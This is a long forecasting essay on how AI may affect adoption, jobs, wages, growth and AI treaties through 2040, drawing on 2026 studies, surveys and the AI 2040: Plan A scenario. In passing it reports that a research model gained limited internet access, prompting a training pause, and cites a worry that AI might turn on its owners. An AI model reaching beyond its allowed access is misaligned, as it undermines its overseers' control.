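Two 2026 studies of programmers help explain why individual gains may not improve a company's results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply broken, but weaker evidence that the developers produced twice as much of value, because people told to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces.

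Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Releases therefore grew roughly in proportion to coding activity raised to the power of 0.25 (2.8^0.25 ≈ 1.3). If that relationship held at higher levels, ten times as much coding would produce only about 1.8 times as many releases.

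The gap between faster coding and more releases may not last. Companies still have to review, test and plan releases, but AI could get better at all of these. Each release may also contain more, which a count of releases would miss. Downloads are harder to increase, because users have limited time and don't need twice as many apps. A projection that starts from faster coding should therefore apply a separate discount at each step from coding to releases, use and revenue.

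### Robots and physical work

A developer can run a new model on any suitable chip within minutes, but someone has to build, deliver, install and repair every robot. A robot's mistakes can also injure people, which makes testing slower. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed about 542,000 robots in 2024, the fourth year in a row above 500,000.

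If the number of industrial robots grows by 9% a year, it would reach about 18.5 million at the end of 2040. Reaching 100 million would take growth of 21% a year for 16 years, and even that would be only about one robot for every 35 workers in the world. Better AI could make robots useful in many more places, so growth may be faster than in the past. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so the world can mass-produce complex machines, but the car industry took decades to reach that scale.

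Self-driving taxis, which are further along than household robots, provided 0.27% of US rideshare trips at the end of 2024. For the end of 2030, LEAP's median expert forecast 20%, the median superforecaster 8% and the median member of the public 12%. With a ceiling of 100%, the experts' forecast requires a k of about 0.75, twice the internet's rate, and the superforecasters' requires 0.58. A service that starts in a few cities can grow faster, but the experts are assuming that companies can build fleets and win permission from local authorities faster than households went online.

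### Could AI agents speed up their own adoption?

An AI agent might fit into a company without the kind of redesign that factories needed for electric motors. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a "drop-in remote worker" would be much easier to adopt than a chatbot, because a company could give it an account and assign it work as it would a new employee. The agent could read the manuals, connect the old software and train the staff. Aschenbrenner thought companies might therefore skip much of the slow work of fitting weaker models into their processes, and that AI's economic value could jump when such agents arrived. If he is right, a curve fitted to today's use is of little help in forecasting use in the 2030s.

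Recent data are compatible with some acceleration. The share of US businesses using AI rose by 2.5 percentage points from mid-November 2025 to mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points from then until early October. The curve with a 100% ceiling gives 3.1 and 3.9 points for the same periods. Better agents could be the reason, but a few months of survey data aren't enough to distinguish their effect from chance or from ordinary growth among firms already planning to adopt AI.

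The main counter-argument is that much of the delay is legal and organisational, not technical. An agent can't accept legal liability for a mistake, persuade a manager to give up part of a department, or give itself permission to see patient records. Only 26% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Employees whose managers actively support AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently, though managers may also be more supportive where AI is more useful. People also have more work to check as agents do more of it.

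New companies can avoid some of these obstacles by organising around agents from the start. Allen cites research showing that younger firms use AI more actively. But new firms need time to win customers from old ones, and they often can't do so in hospitals, schools and government.

Forecasters can express this disagreement as different values of k. With a ceiling of 100%, adoption takes about 4.6/k years to go from 1% of potential users to half. Suppose a reliable office agent reaches its first 1% at the start of 2029. Half of potential users would have it in 2059 at the speed of factory electrification, in early 2041 at the internet's speed, and in early 2038 at the current speed of business AI adoption. If agents doubled the current business speed by handling their own installation, the date would move up to the second half of 2033.

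## Projecting jobs, wages and growth

Employment depends on how much more customers buy when AI lowers prices, so a forecaster can't project it from an adoption curve alone, even a reliable one. Suppose AI doubles what each programmer produces, and the price of software halves as a result. Customers then buy 2^ε times as much software, where ε, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly they respond to the price. Employers then need 2^(ε−1) times as many programmers, which is 41% more if ε is 1.5 and 29% fewer if ε is 0.5.

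### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study automation by breaking each job into tasks. A paralegal searches documents, drafts letters and talks to worried clients. If AI takes over the searching, the paralegal loses that work, but cheaper legal services may also bring in more clients who want someone to talk to. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) argues that AI could take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs. Workers could still lose their jobs, though, because employers can regroup the remaining tasks. If AI does 60% of the work of ten people and demand doesn't grow, four people can do the rest.

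New technology also creates tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. Among chatbot users, about 17% of those whose employers promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did nothing to promote it. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for using AI. Nobody knows whether such tasks will provide work for as many people as AI displaces, and better AI could do some of the tasks too.

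Overall growth depends heavily on the tasks AI can't do. In a simple example, half of all work is office work, half is care, and people want the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes office work ten times as productive, each unit of output takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 times as much labour as before. Output rises by 82%, and care takes up 91% of the labour. Even if office work needed no labour, output could only double. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease. It is weaker when people are willing to switch from expensive services to cheap ones.

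### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the task-based model to produce the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses how low it is: 0.71% in total over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu's published paper lowers the total to 0.66%. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four numbers:

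TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × labour saved per task

Acemoglu's draft used roughly 20%, 23%, 57% and 27%, which multiply to 0.7%. Three of these inputs describe early AI. The 20% is an estimate of what models of GPT-4's generation could affect. The 23% comes from research on how often a computer vision system would cost less than the workers it replaced. The 27% is the average saving in two experiments with early chatbots.

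| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI can do 40% of tasks | 1.4% |
| 80% of those tasks are worth automating | 2.5% |
| AI saves 50% of the labour in each task | 1.3% |
| All three changes | 9.1% |

The last row is about 0.9% a year. According to Karger and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used more generous assumptions and reached a range of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which includes that figure. The number of tasks worth automating matters more than how well AI does them. If AI did the affected tasks with no labour and Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same, it would still add only 2.6%.

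His total already looks too low. US workers reported that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. If they turned all that time into extra output, TFP would rise by about 2.2% × 0.57 = 1.3%, well above his figure for the whole decade. They may not have done so. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the saved time on other work tasks, but nobody measured the value of that work.

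The forum essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects more to Acemoglu's omissions, which it argues include the most important ways AI could affect the economy. His formula covers existing tasks, so it can't capture new products or faster scientific research. Acemoglu didn't expect big effects from AI-driven science within ten years. That view is harder to defend after AI's results in mathematics in 2026, although mathematical results don't raise GDP by themselves.

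### Growth when AI also does the research

Some growth models assume that AI can eventually replace people in both production and research. In a standard model, adding machines has diminishing returns because the number of workers is limited. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). If machines can do every task, doubling them doubles output, and the economy's growth rate at any time is

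growth = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation

If people save 25% of output, yearly output is a third of the value of capital, and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows 3.3% a year. Technology that is twice as productive raises growth to 11.7%, and another doubling raises it to 28%. If AI also does the research, a bigger economy can do more research, so technology improves faster and growth keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

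This is how some economists arrive at "explosive" growth of around 30% a year. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give it roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Those odds are little guide to 2040, but fourteen years of growth at 30% would make an economy 39 times as large, compared with 1.4 times at 2.5%.

The usual objection to forecasts of extraordinary growth is Baumol's cost disease. If 10% of tasks still needed people, and tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, output could rise at most tenfold. But growing tenfold by the end of 2040 takes 18% a year, so this limit alone doesn't rule out extraordinary growth before then. Physical equipment would limit growth sooner. Many tasks require physical work, so machines can't do every task without enough robots, and the number of industrial robots has been growing by about 9%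 a year.

The outlook for wages in these models is much less encouraging. An employer won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. In a model by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, paid work has likewise almost ended by 2040. Wages could rise for years first, because workers would be scarce for the tasks AI still couldn't do. Rising wages in the early 2030s would therefore be weak evidence against a later collapse.

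### The Chicago Fed study

Karger and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, asked forecasters to separate AI's capabilities from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

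Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

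Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the US, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario. The "AI experts" group combines company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
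| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation was about 62% in early 2026. If it falls steadily between 2030 and 2050, the economists' forecasts for those years imply about 59.5% at the end of 2040, or about 57% in the scenario where AI progresses rapidly. The ranges are very wide. Combining the economists' individual forecasts for that scenario gives a 10% chance that participation in 2050 is above 64.7% and about a 14% chance that it is below 45%.

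The economists' overall growth forecast is low partly because they expect modest growth even if AI progresses rapidly. For 2025 to 2029, their median forecasts were 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the probabilities the economists gave each scenario produces their overall forecast of 2.5%. With the same medians, someone who gave rapid progress a 50% chance and moderate progress 40% would still get only 2.9%. Anyone who forecasts 10% growth therefore has to disagree with the economists about what rapid AI progress does to an economy.

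Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed mainly about what would happen within a given scenario. Those differences made up 16.1% of the total variance in forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, while differences about which scenario was likely made up 0.3%. For labor force participation in 2050, the figures were 39.7% and 0.2%. Most of the remaining variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

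The economist Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about AI. The two findings may describe different people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack those with the most extreme expectations, and they capped growth forecasts at 10% when combining them. The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI capability, so one respondent could picture AI that barely qualifies and another something far stronger, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past values.

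The respondents answered before most of 2026's advances in AI, but newer information may not change such forecasts much. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than these respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

Economists also expect workers' share of income to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% after rapid progress. Total pay could still be higher in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast, because the economy would be 25% larger. Combining the medians puts total labour income about 13% higher, and labour income per person in the labour force about 19% higher. Total pay would be lower than in the overall forecast only if labour's share fell below about 40%. Even with a 19% average gain, many people could be worse off, including those who no longer had a job.

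### What the employment data show

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to reduce employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

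Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers with their tasks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing. Even a large effect on young workers in exposed jobs would barely show in national figures. If they are 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall is about 0.6% of employment.

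Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming to estimate how much of it AI caused. It remains when they leave out technology companies or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Some of the trends also began before generative AI.

The Danish evidence is a more serious challenge. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their surveys to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users fared no differently from similar non-users, and the data rule out average effects above 2%. Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

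The simplest reading is that something other than AI caused most of the early Danish decline. AI could still be responsible if employers hired less in anticipation of it, or if companies without AI lost business to those that had it, since a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects. We can infer less about 2026 from this evidence, because it ends before AI agents were in common use.

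Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. That summer should have been a good time to see whether AI was keeping graduates out of work. Fairlie and Wu also counted those who wanted a job but weren't searching. This broader unemployment rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase.

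These results are compatible with the ADP data if young people are taking different jobs. Imagine 100 people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten move from exposed jobs to the others, the exposed group becomes 18% smaller than the other group, although nobody has lost work. A 19% gap therefore doesn't mean that 19% of jobs were lost. The people who move may still be worse off, so a projection should track which jobs young people get as well as how many are unemployed.

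Other 2026 evidence is mixed:

- The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would suggest, a shortfall of about 4.5%, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.
- The Yale Budget Lab found no connection in October between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).
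- Productivity growth in information, finance and professional services has risen from 2.2% a year to 5.0% since 2022, according to an analyst whom Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, cites. Output per worker can rise this way because companies employ fewer people, even if they produce no more.
- Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment.

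The last result is the opposite of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that employment had adjusted but base pay had not. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among low earners, whose wages had grown unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may be a return to normal.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job losses through claims for unemployment insurance. Claims show layoffs quickly, but a graduate who hasn't found a job usually can't file one. If AI continues to affect hiring first, the share of new hires with little experience would be a better early indicator. At the 15 largest technology companies, this share is about 7%, down from 15% in 2023, and LEAP's median expert expects it to be only 7.8% in 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

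### How earlier job forecasts have fared

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They labelled 70 occupations by hand and used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702. US employment has since grown by more than 20 million.

This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, because they estimated what machines could technically do, though many people read their 47% as a forecast of job losses. The figure also depends on treating each occupation as a unit. A study for the OECD looked instead at the tasks individual workers did, and found only 9% of jobs at high risk. More recently, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines what language models could do in theory with data on how people use them. That is a better guide to the next few years, but it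 will miss jobs that only a future model can do.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan, yet the US still has a shortage of radiologists. Hinton's mistake was to predict demand for an occupation from AI's expected progress on one of its tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and demand for scans has kept growing. Hinton later said he had been talking only about image analysis.

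The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes more cautious ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations. They usually get the direction right, largely because growing occupations tend to keep growing, so extending past trends does nearly as well. Because the bureau assumes full employment in the final year, its projections can't predict mass unemployment, but they are a reasonable starting point for estimating how an occupation would change without a sudden break from its past trend.

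More dramatic forecasts remain unresolved. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

### Subtracting ageing and the business cycle

Labour force participation will fall in the 2030s even if AI has no effect, because the population is ageing and older people are less likely to work. Suppose 22% of adults are over 65, and that 19% of them are in the labour force, compared with 74% of younger adults. Overall participation is 0.78 × 74 + 0.22 × 19 ≈ 61.9%. If the share of adults over 65 rises to 26%, participation falls to 59.7%, even with no change in the rate for either age group. These round numbers are close to the actual US figures.

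Karger and colleagues tried to remove such effects by using the slow scenario as a baseline. Economists expected labor force participation to fall by 2.8 points to 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress was slow, and by 7 points to 55% if it was rapid. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the fall in the rapid scenario, which the study's abstract rounds to "roughly half". In a population of about 270 million adults, that difference is about 11 million people.

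The drop attributed to AI would be larger against the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 62.1% average participation for 2046 to 2050. The whole fall to 55% would then be due to AI. That is 7.1 points, or about 19 million people, compared with 4.2 points under the other baseline. The CBO may be too optimistic about participation, and its forecast may already include some effect from AI. But the choice of baseline changes the result so much that forecasters should state which one they use.

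Recessions can have effects just as large over short periods. Labour force participation fell from 63.3% to 60.1% between February and April 2020, more than the 2.2-point gap that economists expect in 2030 between slow and rapid AI progress. Smaller swings are common. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, judged the US labour market stronger in October than two or three months earlier, but weaker than in September. Comparing exposed occupations with others in the same month removes some of this variation if the recession affects both equally, but office work and construction, for instance, often respond differently to higher interest rates.

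Labor force participation can also fall because people choose to stop working. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 percentage points by 2030. If a government introduced one in response to AI, it would be hard to tell workers displaced by AI from those who chose to stop working.

A projection could date the start of large-scale displacement of workers by AI to when labour force participation among people aged 25 to 54 falls at least 3 percentage points below its 2026 level and stays there for two years outside a recession, with the largest falls in employment in occupations exposed to AI. The age limit removes most of the effect of an ageing population, and the two-year requirement excludes short shocks. If a basic income is in place, the condition should also include a measure of how many of those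 who left work say they want a job.

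## Projecting laws, treaties and company rules

Forecasters can project laws and treaties, which follow no smooth trend, by checking how long comparable rules took and how often comparable proposals succeeded, then adjusting for current evidence.

### From first proposal to force

| Rule | Starting point | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | October 2001 | 45 days |
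| EU AI Act | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 3.3 years |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | Nordic countries' draft, April 1983 | January 1989 | 5.7 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's proposal at the UN, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11.4 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Geneva disarmament talks take up the subject, 1968 | April 1997 | About 29 years |

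Where to start counting is partly a choice. If the Chemical Weapons Convention is counted from the first full American draft in 1984, the interval falls to 13 years.

The end date can be just as unclear. The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The condition "the EU regulates high-risk AI" could therefore be met 3.3 years after the first proposal, when the Act entered into force, or more than seven years after it, when the last of these rules apply. An entry condition should use the date when companies must start to comply.

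Congress could pass the PATRIOT Act so quickly partly because officials had proposed many of its provisions years earlier. A shock can remove opposition in weeks, but it can't produce inspectors or monitoring equipment, and no single legislature can bring a treaty into force.

Prominent calls to pause or cap AI training began in March 2023. Counting from then, a treaty that took as long as one of the three in the table would enter into force in late 2028, mid-2034 or 2052. The table leaves out every proposal that failed, so these dates are not a forecast.

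### A treaty that has never existed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. A forecaster can define the event as a treaty in force that binds at least those two countries and caps the compute used in a training run.

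No such treaty has ever existed, so its past frequency is zero. Laplace's rule avoids concluding that its probability is zero too. If an event has happened in s of n past periods, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next period at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If we treat every underlying rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any data, then an event that has never happened in n periods has a chance of m / (n + m + 1) of happening at least once in the next m periods.

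After four years of failure, from 2023 to 2026, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/6, or 17%. The chance by the end of 2040 depends on when the count starts and on the unit of time.

| Count starts | Unit | Periods without a treaty | Chance by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prominent calls, March 2023 | Months | 45 | 79% |
| First prominent calls, March 2023 | Years | 4 | 74% |
| First prominent calls, March 2023 | 14-year periods | 0 | 50% |
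| AI becomes a research field, 1956 | Years | 70 | 16% |
| AI becomes a research field, 1956 | 14-year periods | 5 | 14% |

The choice of time unit matters a lot when the record is short, but hardly at all once it is long. A common mistake is to treat the monthly chance as constant. After 45 months without a treaty, the chance of one in the next month is 1/47, and applying that to all 168 months gives a 97% chance of a treaty in that period. The correct figure is 79%, because each further month without a treaty should lower the estimate.

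Neither starting date is satisfactory. Hardly anyone wanted to cap AI training before 2023, so most of the 70 years provide little evidence. A four-year record is too short to outweigh the rule's generous starting assumption.

A better reference class is proposals to restrict other dangerous technologies. The end of 2040 is almost 18 years after March 2023. The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force within 18 years of the first proposal. Five other proposals did not: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, the comprehensive nuclear test ban, the ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and the UN convention against human cloning. With two successes in seven, Laplace's rule gives 3/9, or 33%. If the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests counts as a success for the test ban,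 the estimate rises to 4/9, or 44%. Seven cases picked from memory can't settle the matter, but this class at least includes failures.

Most current evidence suggests a lower estimate than that. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) bases its conclusion on six weeks in which the G7 included AI executives in its leaders' meeting and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with all 193 member states invited. However, Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* recounts that the American and Chinese presidents have pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The pledge is brief and doesn't restrict AI development, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI.

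Suppose a forecaster starts with a 33% chance of a treaty, which is odds of 1 to 2, and thinks this evidence is half as likely if a treaty is coming as if it isn't. The odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. A chance near 20% by the end of 2040 seems a reasonable starting point, with most of that probability after 2030.

### The rules in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

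The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that board reviews are also due by the January deadline. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. These deadlines make good early questions for a projection, provided forecasters treat whether a company hired an auditor and what the auditor could see as separate questions.

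China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. Although the list is only a draft, exporters already have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the controls count as in force.

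Companies can change their own rules within days. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. These pauses would meet a projected stage's entry condition of "a leading company pauses training for safety reasons", although most people's lives didn't change. The condition needs a minimum length and scope, such as three months and two companies.

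A forecast about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk has to name the law, the court and the date, because courts have ruled differently on two such designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) covers both rulings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Such courts rehear well under 1% of the cases they decide, though a split vote in a prominent case improves the odds.

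Anthropic's dispute with the US government began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Governments can therefore weaken a company's restrictions as well as add to them, and a projection that assumes rules only get stricter will miss this.

### How long voluntary commitments last

The accord's signatories have made promises before. In 2023 the Biden White House began collecting voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and 16 companies eventually made them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed,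 especially on security.

Other commitments ended outright:

- OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible ten months later.
- President Biden's executive order on AI lasted under 15 months before President Trump revoked it.
- Anthropic promised in September 2023 not to train a model without adequate safeguards guaranteed in advance, and dropped the promise in February 2026, after 29 months.
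- The US, the UK and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed after 34 months.

This list contains only commitments that ended, so it can't give a survival rate. It does suggest that commitments are at risk when a competitor pulls ahead or a new leader takes office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a projection shouldn't extend the 2026 accord into the 2030s unless Congress has made it law by then.

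### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed institutional path to 2040 that anyone has written. It is a recommendation, told as a story in which a US–China agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. American leaders choose well because the authors decided they would, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

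The steps below mostly follow Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, who read the version current in October.

| Year | Institutional step | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law | EU AI Act: 3.3 years from proposal to force |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal and China accepts; both declare their chips, admit inspectors and pause new training; most countries join by December | Three treaties: 5.7 to 29 years |
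| 2030 | Training resumes, and companies must make their research public | Chemical weapons inspectors visit private plants, but firms keep their trade secrets |
| 2032–33 | Governments cap computing power and robots, and permit fees pay every American adult a dividend | EU carbon trading: 3.2 years from proposal to start |
| 2034 | Each side's new data centres stand where its rival could seize them | None |
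| 2035 | Developers stop at the level of top human experts | The nuclear test halt: 34 months |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits and institutions hand power to AI | None |

The 2029 step departs furthest from the record, because it fits into one year what took the fastest treaty in the first table almost six years. The verification equipment isn't ready either. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

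Meanwhile, US output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and the dividend rises from $45,000 that year to about $1 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of Americans in paid work at 8% by 2036–37, while Hamamoto puts it at 17% in 2038. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called such growth close to "science fantasy". His doubt also matters for the institutions, because if growth is ordinary, the deal has to survive without the dividend that keeps voters behind it.

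The authors' own odds, as Hamamoto collects them, make the recommended path one of the least likely.

| Path the US takes from 2029 | Chance, across five authors |
|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% |
| The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% |
| Sabotage China's programme | 8–15% |
| Plan A | 3–15% |

Rodriguez and Cox report a probability of 5–20% for a broader event, Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare.

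### Whether the deal would last

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. The co-author separately estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on track to do so.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) takes its precedents from arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In a slightly larger set of six agreements, four lasted at least ten years: the two START treaties, the ABM treaty on missile defence and the INF treaty on medium-range missiles. The Iran deal and the 1994 agreement with North Korea did not. Laplace's rule of succession then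 gives a base rate of (4 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 63%. The paper's estimate of 50% should be lower than this, because none of those agreements required a country to hold back its most valuable industry.

If the yearly risk of collapse is constant, a 50% chance of lasting ten years becomes 47% over the eleven years from the end of 2029 to the end of 2040. Multiplying that by the 3–15% chance that Plan A is adopted on schedule gives a 1.4–7% chance that it is both adopted on schedule and still intact at the end of 2040.

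Friedman's main objection is that Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't make it want to keep them. Friedman adds that a president would also need the support of Congress, the courts and, for a formal treaty, the Senate.

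Kokotajlo compares the deal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. But that treaty let the US and four other countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas Plan A would require the leader to give up much of its lead, so the comparison supports Friedman's view more than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo also cites the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other, though the same enemy had already attacked both countries. He argues that a US government could have similar motives, because AI might turn on its owners or help a president become a dictator, which nuclear weapons can't do.

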